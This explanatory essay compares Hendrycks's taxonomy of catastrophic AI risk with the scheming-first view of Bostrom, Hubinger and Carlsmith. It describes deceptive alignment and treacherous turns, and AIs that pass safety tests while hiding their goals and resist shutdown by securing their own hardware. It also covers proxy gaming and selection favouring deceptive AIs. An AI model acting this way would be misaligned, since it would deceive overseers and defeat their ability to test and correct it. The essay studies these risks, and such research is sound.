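# Dan Hendrycks's four sources of catastrophic AI risk and the case for putting scheming first

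## What scheming is and why some researchers put it first

In AI safety research, scheming means that an AI system behaves well during training and testing because a good record will help it gain power later. Researchers worry that ordinary methods for training advanced AI could produce such a system by accident, and that its developers would trust it because of its record. Some think scheming is the main danger from AI, or at least the problem a safety plan has to solve first. Others count it as one of several dangers, alongside people using AI as a weapon, companies and countries racing to deploy it, and ordinary accidents.

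Dan Hendrycks takes the broader view. AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an undated profile by a fellowship programme for AI researchers, describes him as an adviser to the AI companies xAI and Scale AI and as executive director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does safety research and argues for policies to reduce the largest risks. When the interviewer asked what safety researchers worry about, Hendrycks started with malicious use, and said his own focus was estimating whether AI could help someone make a bioweapon or attack critical infrastructure. In 2023 he and colleagues at CAIS divided catastrophic AI risks, meaning those that could do devastating harm to vast numbers of people, into malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. They treated deception as one of several ways an AI could go rogue. He and the main writers on scheming do not seem to have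 debated the point directly, so any account of their disagreement has to be pieced together from separate texts.

### The treacherous turn and deceptive alignment

The best-known early version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In his story, automation gets safer for years as it gets smarter. Driverless vehicles have fewer accidents, military robots do less collateral damage, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and its behaviour also improves as its intelligence grows. They let it out, and the result is disaster. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and, once it is strong enough, begins without warning to act on its real goal. In his account, greater intelligence makes AI safer only up to a point, after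 which it makes AI more dangerous.

Bostrom's concept covers more than pretence. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might work honestly and usefully for years, until it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve that goal more effectively. He also imagines an AI that deliberately malfunctions in some reassuring way and accepts being shut down, because the engineers will then put more trust in a successor with a similar goal.

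The story doesn't explain how a machine-learning system would acquire a hidden goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed a mechanism in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score on an objective, which they call the base objective. The resulting network may itself search for plans that serve a goal. Nobody specifies this inner goal, which is whatever goal happened to produce good scores in training, and it can differ from the base objective. In deceptive alignment, the system has a different goal but acts during training as if it shared the base objective, because otherwise training would change its goal.

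Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this:

1. The system's goal has to extend past the next update to its parameters. Otherwise it has no reason to care what the update does.
2. The system has to grasp that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea what the objective is. Otherwise it sees no reason to give anything up now.
3. It has to expect the threat of modification to end one day. Otherwise waiting gains it nothing.

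Their toy example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and only the first two runs are training. If it heads for B in training, its developers' method rewrites its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three. A robot that knows these rules can therefore reach B more often by pretending during training that its goal is A.

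The damage from scheming shows only when the system defects. Until then, the system has a strong reason to look for signs that training is over. Hubinger and colleagues suggest some signs that developers could hardly fake, such as the factors of a very large number that no one has yet factored. They also point out that a system unable to tell training from deployment might do best by defecting at random some of the time, which would give testers a chance to catch it. They caution that showing the three conditions are possible does not show they are likely.

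### Carlsmith's case for and against

Joe Carlsmith's long report *Scheming AIs* (2023), written while he was at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is mainly about how likely scheming is. It mostly avoids the phrase "deceptive alignment", because people had come to use it for several different things, and sorts the possibilities by what the AI is after. An AI rewarded in training for collecting gold coins might end up wanting gold coins, or gold things in general if coins were the only gold things it ever encountered. It might instead care about the reward itself, whatever earns it. Carlsmith reserves the word "schemer" for a fourth kind of AI that training might produce, which cares about something unrelated and long-term, such as the number of paperclips in the world, and collects coins because a good record now will leave it, or other AIs, with more power later.

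In Carlsmith's terms, the reward-seeker and the schemer both "game" training, meaning that they understand how training works and aim at a good score. They differ under what he calls an honest test. If a reward-seeker is truthfully told that bad behaviour will be rewarded, it should behave badly in plain view. A schemer has a reason to hold back, because it could lose everything it is waiting for if it reveals itself.

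Scheming in this strict sense requires three things. The AI must have situational awareness, meaning it knows that it is a model in training and what training rewards. It must have a goal that extends beyond the "episode", the period over which training pushes it to care about consequences. And it must conclude that scoring well now is a good route to power later. Carlsmith expects situational awareness more or less by default in AIs that do real work with access to the internet, but he is much less sure of the other two.

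Carlsmith's main reason for concern is a counting argument. To score well without scheming, an AI needs a fairly specific goal that matches what training rewards. A schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal, provided scheming works, so far more scheming goals than non-scheming goals lead to high scores. Carlsmith draws a loose conclusion from this, that there are many ways to end up with a schemer and that the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He does not think the count directly gives a probability. Similarly, if Bob likes Mexican food, it hardly matters for predicting where he will eat that his neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

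He sketches two ways it could happen. An AI might develop a long-term goal early in training that happens to produce good scores, and that goal might start to motivate scheming once the AI understands its situation. Or the AI might come to understand its situation while it has a goal that earns middling scores, and the easiest way to improve those scores might be a change that turns it into a schemer. One problem with the second route is that training works by tiny changes, each of which has to raise the score, and a model only partly changed into a schemer may score no better than an honest one.

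However, scheming might be a poor strategy. Training keeps changing an AI, possibly including its goals, even while it behaves as its trainers want. Carlsmith compares this to someone who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting their brain to make them a better bricklayer. That person could well end up caring about bricks. The AI's goal also has to last until escape is feasible, which may take several generations of models. For example, a GPT-6 too weak to escape would have to influence GPT-7 and rely on it to influence GPT-8.

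A schemer also has to do extra thinking. It must work out that good scores serve its goal, and keep checking whether a chance to escape is real or a trap. In a toy calculation, Carlsmith supposes that working out the value of good scores takes ten steps out of at most 10,000, or about 0.1% of the model's computation. Some people expect schemers because their goals can be simpler, but he estimates that a simpler goal saves no more than a millionth of the model's parameters. These are rough guesses about an imaginary network, but they suggest that training could select against schemers, and training is highly selective. Even if there were 2<sup>100</sup> scheming goals for every non-scheming one, 100 updates that each halved the remaining possibilities would cancel the advantage.

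Carlsmith put the overall chance at about 25% that a model would perform well in substantial part as a way of seeking power for itself or other AIs. The estimate assumes a somewhat better-than-human model that coherently pursues goals and understands its situation. It also assumes that developers trained the model on varied, lengthy, real-world tasks with the standard methods of 2023, which were prediction of large amounts of data followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The figure is not a forecast of catastrophe, and he says it came from his gut. In slides on *Scheming AIs* from February 2024, he lowered it to "maybe 20%". He also wrote in 2023 that no one had yet seen scheming arise naturally in an AI; relevant experiments began to appear the next year.

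Evaluators such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, now use "scheming" more broadly, to mean any covert pursuit of an AI's own goals. An agent that secretly disables a monitor because it is in the way of its current task can count as scheming under this definition, but it counts under Carlsmith's only if it also behaved well in training in order to gain power. The rates of scheming found in such evaluations therefore can't be used to test his 25% estimate.

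### The worst danger or the first problem

Writers who put scheming first may mean that it is the most likely way for AI to go badly wrong, or the worst. Or they may mean that researchers have to deal with scheming before they can trust the other results of a safety plan. The arguments for these two claims are different.

Carlsmith accepts only part of the claim about danger. He calls schemers the scariest kind of misaligned AI because they do the most to hide and have the strongest motive to sabotage safety work early, while people still depend on AI to help with it. But by his own estimate, most models of the kind he describes would not be schemers. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls a violent AI takeover the highest-stakes version of the alignment problem and adds that AI can obviously cause many other problems. A takeover would not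 require a schemer, since an AI that cares only about its reward might seize control of whatever gives out the reward.

The claim about order is stronger, I think the reader will find, once the problem of testing is in view.

The case for putting scheming first depends on what developers can learn from safe tests. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (August 2025), Carlsmith starts from the fact that no one can safely test whether an AI would turn down a real chance to take over. Developers have to test it where it can do little harm and infer how it will act where it could do a great deal. His plan has four steps: get the AI to follow instructions in safe situations, make sure it is not faking, establish that its good behaviour will carry over to dangerous situations, and give it instructions that rule out harm. Ruling out scheming is the second step, but the third depends on it. Researchers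 can learn how an honest AI's behaviour carries over by studying it across different safe settings, but a scheming AI can shape the results to mislead them.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned and that aligned models pass a safety test 95% of the time, so 855 of the 900 aligned models pass. If misaligned models pass 20% of the time, 20 of them pass, and a pass cuts the chance that a model is misaligned from 10% to about 2.3%. If the 100 are instead schemers that pass 99% of the time, 99 of them pass, and the chance after a pass is about 10.4%, so developers learn nothing useful from the result. The chance rises slightly because aligned models sometimes fail by honest mistake, while schemers take more care to pass.

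This matters even if schemers are uncommon. If only 25 of the 100 misaligned models are schemers and the pass rates stay the same, about 40 misaligned models pass, and about 25 of those are schemers. Schemers make up a quarter of the misaligned models before the test but more than half of those that pass it. Someone could therefore think scheming fairly unlikely and still want to work on it first.

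In 2015 the law lecturer John Danaher objected to this kind of reasoning in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. He noted that the obvious reply to Bostrom is to test an AI thoroughly before releasing it, but that the treacherous turn blocks this reply however well the tests go. He compared this to the religious argument that suffering which looks pointless may serve a purpose beyond human understanding. If no amount of good behaviour can count as evidence of safety, he argued, either Bostrom's position is flawed or there is even more reason to worry than Bostrom supposed.

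The objection has force against anyone who treats the 99% in the illustration as fixed, but Carlsmith wants researchers to lower it. He proposes honest tests, tools that read a model's internal processes, and fake opportunities to go rogue, though he doubts that fakes will fool a very capable AI. He also suggests studying the ingredients of scheming separately, in models that do not yet combine them. After detecting a schemer, developers still have to remove the scheming, and training the model until the detector stops firing may just produce a schemer that hides better. Developers can reduce that risk, but not eliminate it, by keeping the detector out of training and using it to check the finished model. Carlsmith remained "very worried" about this step.

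The argument about order also applies only to evidence that comes from an AI's own behaviour, including safety tests and any research or monitoring that developers hand over to AI. It applies much less to a company's defences against thieves who want to steal a model, or a government's efforts to track AI chips, since people can check those without knowing whether any model is scheming. Safeguards against misuse fall somewhere in between. A schemer that refuses to help a terrorist during tests would probably keep refusing real terrorists as long as it had something to hide, but its developers would be wrong about why it refused, and so about how long it would keep refusing.

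## March 2023: Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) asks which AI systems in a population people will keep and copy, whereas Carlsmith and Hubinger's group ask what a single system might learn in training. Hendrycks argues that the AIs that spread most widely will probably be ones that deceive people and gain power over them, even if nobody sets out to build such systems.

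He relies on two premises: that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competing companies and countries can't choose designs for safety alone, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls an organism or an AI selfish if it tends to spread its own information, such as genes or code, at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. For example, male lions often kill other males' cubs, which makes the mothers readier to mate again, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long.

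The definition is so broad that an AI that takes over a task and puts people out of work counts as selfish even if it has no concept of human beings. A reader could accept that selection will favour such AIs without expecting a catastrophe. To reach that conclusion, Hendrycks adds that AIs will become far more capable than people, who may then be unable to stop the ones that spread at their expense.

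### The conditions for selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection:

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these involves genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Chrome added features that users liked, and they downloaded it. Internet Explorer grew slow and insecure and lost its users. Microsoft replaced it with a browser that runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

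He thinks AIs will easily meet all three conditions. They will vary because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them, and because a group of different models usually makes better predictions than one. They will retain traits because developers modify earlier models, and even those who train a model from scratch reuse old designs and data. They will differ in fitness because people copy the AIs that serve them well. But an AI can also spread because it only seems useful or is hard to switch off. When a company cuts back, it is more likely to keep an AI that its daily operations depend on than one it can easily do without.

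Hendrycks concludes that selection among AIs is certain and that only its strength is in doubt. It will be stronger if AIs are numerous and varied, change quickly and compete intensely. By his own account, musical genres and car designs also meet the three conditions for selection. He doesn't claim that everything that evolves is a danger to people, so his argument depends on which traits spread.

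His main example is the limits that companies place on their AIs. Suppose one company tells its AI "never break the law" and a rival tells its own "don't get caught breaking the law". The rival's AI can do everything the first one can, and can also break the law when that looks profitable and safe. It might gain an advantage even if it does so very rarely. Its owner then gains business, and other companies copy it. The advantage depends on the AI judging the risk well, and would vanish if customers or regulators could see how loose its limits were and punished the company.

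### The Price equation

Hendrycks supports the three conditions with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. He doesn't write it out, but its usual form is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z measures a trait in each agent, w is the number of successors that agent leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term covers any change between agents and their successors, and is zero if copying is exact. So a trait becomes more common if the agents that have it leave more copies, unless something alters it between generations.

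To illustrate with numbers invented for this report, suppose that 10 of 100 agents deceive people when unobserved, and that these 10 spread 1.2 times as fast as the rest. Let z be 1 for the deceivers and 0 for the others. The average of w is then 1.02 and the covariance is 0.018, so the deceivers' share rises by about 1.8 percentage points, from 10% to 11.8%. Their share exceeds half after 13 generations.

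If oversight removes one in ten deceivers in each generation, they still become the majority, but only after 29 generations. If it removes more than one in six, their share falls. The equation holds in both cases, so it can't show that deception will spread. That depends on whether people can find and remove the deceivers fast enough.

### Why tests can miss deception

Developers test AIs for deception and train against it, but Hendrycks replies that this works only on behaviour they can see. Similarly, when the US government required emissions tests for cars, Volkswagen installed software that made its engines run more cleanly during the test than on the road, so regulators who meant to reward clean cars ended up rewarding cars that passed the test.

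He makes the same point about people, drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations, yet both persist. Boehm thinks this is because predatory people usually restrain themselves when they might be punished, and so pass on their inclinations to their children. An AI that understood its circumstances could likewise behave well during testing and badly afterwards. Hendrycks adds that an AI that keeps adapting after release might have only slight selfish tendencies when developers test it, and develop stronger ones as it gains power.

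A change to the illustration shows how this could defeat oversight that seems to be working. Suppose five of the ten deceivers are clumsy and five are careful, and in each generation oversight removes 40% of the clumsy ones but only 5% of the careful ones. At first it removes 22.5% of all deceivers, well above one in six, and their share falls for two generations. But the careful ones keep multiplying, and by the fifth generation the deceivers' share is above 10% again and nearly all of them are careful.

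Hendrycks thinks it would help to read an AI's beliefs directly and check that it reports them truthfully, but that selection could still favor AIs that mislead people without lying. He cites the biologist Robert Trivers, who argued that humans evolved to deceive themselves because this makes them better at deceiving others. In one survey, 94% of academics put themselves in the top half of their field. An AI that sincerely believed a dangerous plan was harmless would pass a perfect lie detector, and people might prefer it to a rival that kept raising doubts. Hendrycks offers no experiment in which AIs evolve this way, so this is only a possibility. If it happened, it would be a problem for a safety plan that relied on catching schemers, because schemers know what they are hiding and these AIs would not.

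### How this differs from scheming

Hendrycks counts deceptive alignment as one example of selfish behaviour, so his account allows for scheming. But a population can become more deceptive without any AI in it meeting Carlsmith's conditions for a schemer. For example, a company might try out several customer-service agents and keep copying the ones that mark the most complaints as resolved. If some agents mark complaints as resolved too readily, most of the company's agents could be doing so after a few rounds, though none of them has a secret aim.

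Building a safe AI also wouldn't end the danger, because Hendrycks expects other developers to build less scrupulous AIs that will outcompete it. On this view, a company could use a reliable test for scheming to decide which of its own models to trust, but the test wouldn't reduce the danger from a competitor that didn't use it.

He also disagrees with earlier writers about what a dangerous AI would want. Carlsmith's counting argument allows for a schemer obsessed with paperclips, but Hendrycks thinks such an AI would do badly against AIs without the obsession. In an appendix, he complains that earlier accounts often rely on flaws in training, citing Hubinger's group as an example. He calls such mechanisms fragile and selection robust. This is about as close as he comes in the paper to arguing with the literature on scheming.

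His argument may still need those flaws, because selection can spread deceptive AIs only once some exist. A few might come from users who loosen an AI's limits, as in his example of the two companies, but others might come from the kind of training accident that Hubinger's group describes. The two accounts would then be compatible, since training would occasionally produce a deceptive AI and selection would make such AIs common.

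### The domestication objection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) argued in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". They accept that AIs will probably meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs meet them too, but people have bred many kinds to be meek and obedient, often by killing the ones that attacked humans. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, meaning that no one is choosing, but when people control reproduction, the result depends on what they want. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making copies of itself and competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out AIs that show signs of deceit. They add that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since an army could breed AIs to kill.

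Hendrycks had tried to answer this in advance. He wrote that people who nominally choose which AIs to build are often just doing what keeps them competitive, so the distinction between natural and artificial selection isn't much use. As evidence, he pointed out that engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the field has since moved to far more capable systems that even their creators don't fully understand.

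Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete on their safety records, and the security failures that the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power has become safer too. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than either, because it has so many uses and its workings are so opaque. I would add, on Hendrycks's behalf, that

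 a plane crash is public, while successful deception is not. A dog that bites gives itself away, but breeders would struggle to get rid of a tendency to bite only when nobody could find out.

Boudry and Friederich also consider scheming, citing Carlsmith. They say the argument risks circularity because a schemer must already be selfish. That charge seems too strong, because selection always starts from existing variants. But they also point out that a Darwinian account requires deception to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. Hendrycks's analogies show how it could happen, not that it is happening.

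Animals do sometimes evolve to help each other without a breeder, and Hendrycks considers whether AIs might come to help people in the same way. He thinks the usual mechanisms would mostly lead AIs to help other AIs:

- Animals return favours, but people would have little to offer AIs that were better than them at everything.
- Animals help relatives, who share their genes, but humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs.
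- Cooperative groups can beat selfish ones, but a group made up only of AIs would probably beat one that included people.

Hendrycks allows that more intelligent AIs might be more moral. But people would be safe only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs choose to act on them. Whether these conditions hold matters most if people lose control of which AIs get copied. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs that "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be gravely dangerous.

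### The debate in 2026

Much of the later argument is about how close AI is to evolving outside human control. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. It also explains why breeding AI might go worse than breeding animals. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's article *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers selected for traits that didn't affect their control over the animals, while developers select AIs for intelligence, which could help the AIs escape control.

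Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. The comparison is weak, since he and Friederich had already noted that a chess program has no idea what it is or how it interacts with the world. His argument about the Darwin Gödel Machine is stronger. This 2025 system repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Müller's group sees it as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that humans set the coding tests that decide which agents leave successors. He contrasts it with Tierra, a closed digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there without anyone selecting for them, which supports Hendrycks's premise about selfishness in cases where selection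 is blind.

Boudry also argues that deception currently lowers an AI's fitness because companies respond to it by retraining, but this applies only to deception they detect. In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, which limits testing for rare but catastrophic failures. They cited experiments in which AIs copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say these could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

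Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, sees some merit in Hendrycks's argument but finds little sign in AI of what normally drives natural selection, such as large and varied populations, reproduction and death. A million running copies of one model add very little variation. Even without evolution, Estep expects control to pass gradually to AIs, much as Hendrycks fears, because the people who run them protect them, improve them and obtain resources for them.

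### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes combining several safeguards because he expects each to have flaws. Developers could give an AI an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks harmful actions even when nobody is watching. They could also use other AIs to inspect its internal workings for deception. In the illustration above, these measures would raise the share of deceivers that oversight removes.

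Other proposals would reduce the advantage that deceivers have. Governments could regulate AI much as they regulate aircraft, and rival companies and countries could agree to compete less fiercely. Hendrycks also suggests helping AIs with different goals to band together against any that try to seize power. He warns that this would fail if one AI became stronger than all the rest combined, and would be catastrophic if the group turned on humans. He advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which AIs survive.

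## June 2023: four sources of catastrophic risk, with deception inside one

Three months after his paper on natural selection, Hendrycks fitted its argument into a much wider account of what could go wrong. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the dangers by cause, citing a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy:

- **Malicious use** is an intentional cause. Someone sets out to do harm with AI.
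- **An AI race** is an environmental or structural cause. Competition pushes companies and countries to deploy AI unsafely, though none of them wants the result.
- **Organizational risks** are an accidental cause. Complex systems fail, and so do the organizations that run them.
- **Rogue AIs** are an internal cause. The danger comes from the AI's own goals.

Dan Hendrycks and his coauthors wrote "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" for a general audience. They describe it as an account of what could go wrong, not a prediction. They note that some of the catastrophes are more likely than others and that some rule each other out.

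### Malicious use, races and accidents

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses bioterrorism as its main example of malicious use. It cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and access to create a new pathogen, and argues that AI assistants could make that number many times larger. People might also release AI agents with destructive goals or flood the public with tailored propaganda. The proposed remedies include restricting access to the most dangerous models, improving defences against pandemics, and making developers legally liable for harm. But the paper warns that keeping AI in the hands of a trusted few could also be dangerous, because a government with that much power over its citizens might keep it permanently.

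In a race, people take risks they would otherwise refuse. A military leader might accept a 10% chance of human extinction over a 99% chance of losing a war. Armies that automate retaliation could turn a false alarm into a war before anyone can step in. Companies also neglect safety to compete, as Ford did when it rushed the Pinto to market with a petrol tank that could explode in a rear collision. Over time, firms might hand so much work to AIs that people could no longer manage without them. Hendrycks's evolutionary argument belongs to this chapter. The remedies are mostly political and include safety regulation, international agreements and public control of general-purpose AI.

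Organizational accidents can happen without malice or competitive pressure. The Challenger shuttle, for example, exploded in 1986, when the space race had largely ended. At OpenAI, researchers cleaning up their code accidentally reversed the sign of a reward, and a model they were training to write uplifting text produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" recommends that companies hire outside testers, appoint a chief risk officer, protect their models from theft and assign at least 30% of their research scientists to safety. It also recommends the "Swiss cheese" approach of layering several imperfect safeguards so that each covers holes in the others.

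### How an AI could go rogue

A rogue AI pursues goals against human interests, and people cannot steer it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this danger is unique to AI, unlike terrorism, races and accidents, which can also involve other risky technologies. They say they are turning from persistent threats and robust processes, including evolution, to "more speculative technical mechanisms".

Loss of control could be violent. A rogue AI might steal money, copy itself to poorly monitored data centres or threaten people with a biological weapon. People could also lose control slowly, by handing over one decision after another to AIs that behave well for decades, then finding that they can't take the work back when the AIs go wrong.

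**Proxy gaming** means scoring well on a measurable stand-in for a goal, or proxy, while failing at the goal itself. Developers usually can't measure exactly what they want, so they train an AI on a proxy. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found a spot where it could hit the same three targets over and over. Its boat crashed into others, caught fire and never finished the race, but the AI scored more than it would have by racing.

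The harm can be serious even when the AI is simple. A 2019 study examined healthcare software that used patients' past costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Less money had been spent on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software selected fewer than half as many black patients for extra care as it should have. Hendrycks and colleagues expect more intelligent AIs to find more loopholes, and fear that a very powerful one could pursue a flawed objective without regard for human life. None of this requires concealment, and the boat circled in full view of the researchers.

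**Goal drift** is the risk that an AI's goals, or those of a group of AIs, change after people have set them. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this the most speculative part of the chapter. It could happen through intrinsification, in which an agent comes to want something for its own sake that it first wanted only as a means. People learn to want money because it buys other things, but their brains come to associate it with reward, and some keep accumulating it with nothing in mind to buy. Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever has led to reward, so an AI that keeps meeting some condition when it succeeds might start to seek that condition.

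The goals of an AI that keeps learning after release could drift at any time. Goals could also drift across a group of AIs, either because the AIs imitate one another or because competition favours those with certain goals. A test for scheming would not prevent this, since an AI could pass the test honestly in March and have different goals by June. But drift could also ruin a schemer's plans, as with Carlsmith's bricklayer, whose new love of bricks would be a case of intrinsification, in which a means becomes a goal in itself.

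**Power-seeking.** An AI with a bad goal can do only limited damage while people are strong enough to stop it. Here Hendrycks and colleagues draw heavily on an earlier paper by Carlsmith, so on this point the broad view and the scheming-centered one have a common source. Power helps with almost any goal. Even a robot told to fetch coffee, in an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee if it no longer exists. The authors rest their concern on three premises, which they call plausible but not certain:

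1. People will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
2. Perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which may still look attractive enough to deploy.
3. Some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

The paper's experimental evidence is modest. OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek, and the hiders learned to build shelters from objects around them, although they were rewarded only for staying hidden. This shows that training can produce useful intermediate steps that nobody asked for, but it falls far short of establishing the third premise.

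**Deception.** An AI could learn to hide the warning signs that developers might rely on to catch all these problems early. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives two examples from real systems. Meta's CICERO, which plays the board game Diplomacy, learned to leave out its plans when talking to supposed allies. The Center for AI Safety's shorter summary of the paper adds that Meta had trained CICERO to be honest. In the other example, a robot arm that was supposed to grasp a ball in front of a camera learned to put its hand between the ball and the lens, so that it only appeared to have grasped the ball.

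Both cases show that training can reward a false appearance, though neither system was scheming in Carlsmith's sense. Nothing suggests that CICERO behaved well in training to gain power afterwards, and the robot arm could equally serve as an example of proxy gaming. Hendrycks and colleagues think training already rewards false appearances in language models. People reward these models for answers that sound right, so a model that knows more than its trainers has an incentive to repeat their mistakes.

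"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" then turns to deceptive alignment. It adds that teaching an AI more about human values wouldn't solve the problem, because the AI could be like sociopaths, who understand morality but don't always act on it.

### The "Treacherous Turn" story

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* illustrates the danger with a story. A company trains an AI on long, open-ended tasks in virtual environments, and the AI comes to understand that it is in training. The company tests the AI for bias, for taking more power than a task needs and for other bad behaviour, and trains it further whenever it fails. The company hopes that the AI now wants to help people, but the AI has only learned to pass the tests. It has also acquired a goal of self-preservation, which the further training doesn't remove.

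After release the AI is very helpful, because it understands that otherwise people will shut it down. Users come to trust it, give it more power and supervise it less. Eventually so many people depend on it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive. It then secures some of its hardware against being switched off and starts to pursue goals that harm humans. By the time anyone notices, stopping it is difficult or impossible.

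This AI comes close to Carlsmith's schemer, with self-preservation as its long-term goal. Its makers aren't reckless, and the story mentions no competitor close behind them. Their main mistake is to judge the AI only by its behaviour and retrain it until the behaviour looks right. They also let the world become dependent on it. Elsewhere in the chapter, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* advises companies not to deploy AI where shutting it down would be very costly or infeasible. If the company had followed that advice, the AI might still have schemed, but people would have had a better chance of stopping it.

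### How much weight deception gets

Deception takes up about two of the roughly 45 pages before the references, while the AI race takes up about twelve. The conclusion mentions proxy gaming and goal drift as ways to lose control, but omits both deception and power-seeking. In an appendix of common questions, the authors reject the idea that an AI would need to seek power to be a serious danger. They say people could misuse it, it could do harm through proxy gaming or goal drift, or society could gradually hand power over to it.

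In its recommendations, however, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that controlling AI requires a greater share of technical effort than the other three problems, which social measures can do more to address. It lists four areas for that research. Three would help to expose a deceptive AI: making models report what they believe, making their inner workings easier to understand, and finding and removing hidden abilities. The other, making AI overseers harder to exploit, is mainly a defence against proxy gaming.

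"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also discusses deception outside its chapter on rogue AIs. In the discussion of evolution, it repeats Hendrycks's warning that deceptive AIs could become widespread. In the chapter on organizations, it points out that if testers catch small models deceiving people, larger models may be doing it too, and hiding it better.

The authors serialised the paper online in June 2023, starting with *Catastrophic Risks from AI #1*, and had revised it by October. In June they called deception "a particular concern" because testers could hardly rule it out with the methods they had. In October they dropped that sentence but strengthened the warning at the end of the passage, changing "a risk" to "a severe risk". Both versions include the phrase "more speculative technical mechanisms".

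In October they also dropped a reference to a "fast take-off", in which a single AI rapidly overtakes humans. They added two proposals for stopping rogue AIs that are already running: an off-switch shared by several countries, and legal liability for cloud companies that host such AIs. None of these changes clearly shows that they changed their minds about deception.

Hendrycks and colleagues put no probability on any of the four sources, but in both versions they call failure to stop AI races "the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe". Their evidence is largely historical. For example, President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Such cases show that rivals will run enormous risks, but the authors don't compare races with the other sources.

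The ranking also doesn't contradict the view that scheming is the worst danger. A race could lead a company to release a scheming AI, and the resulting catastrophe would have both causes.

### How the risks feed one another

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* makes a similar point with an example in which a race between companies leads to an organizational failure, which then leads to malicious use. To keep up, one company spends less on information security. Someone leaks its model, which reaches a person who wants to do harm and can now do far more of it.

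Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 2% chance of leaking its model in calm conditions and a 10% chance in a race. A leaked model has a 20% chance of reaching a group bent on mass murder, and the group's attack has a 5% chance of succeeding. The race raises the overall risk from 0.02% to 0.1%, even though nobody in it wants to hurt anyone. Halving the chance of a leak through better security would halve the overall risk, and so would halving the attack's chance of success through pandemic defences.

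Another example in the paper ends with a rogue AI. Under pressure to move fast, a research team mistakes improvements in its models' general abilities for improvements in safety. Powerful models arrive sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to control them, and someone releases one that nobody can control.

Hendrycks and colleagues use examples like these to argue for "broad" interventions. People trying to prevent extinction had mostly favoured "targeted" ones, such as technical research on controlling AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep that research and add regulation, better-run companies and work on harms that fall short of extinction. They argue that ignoring lesser harms makes them seem normal, and that society is increasingly willing to address such harms.

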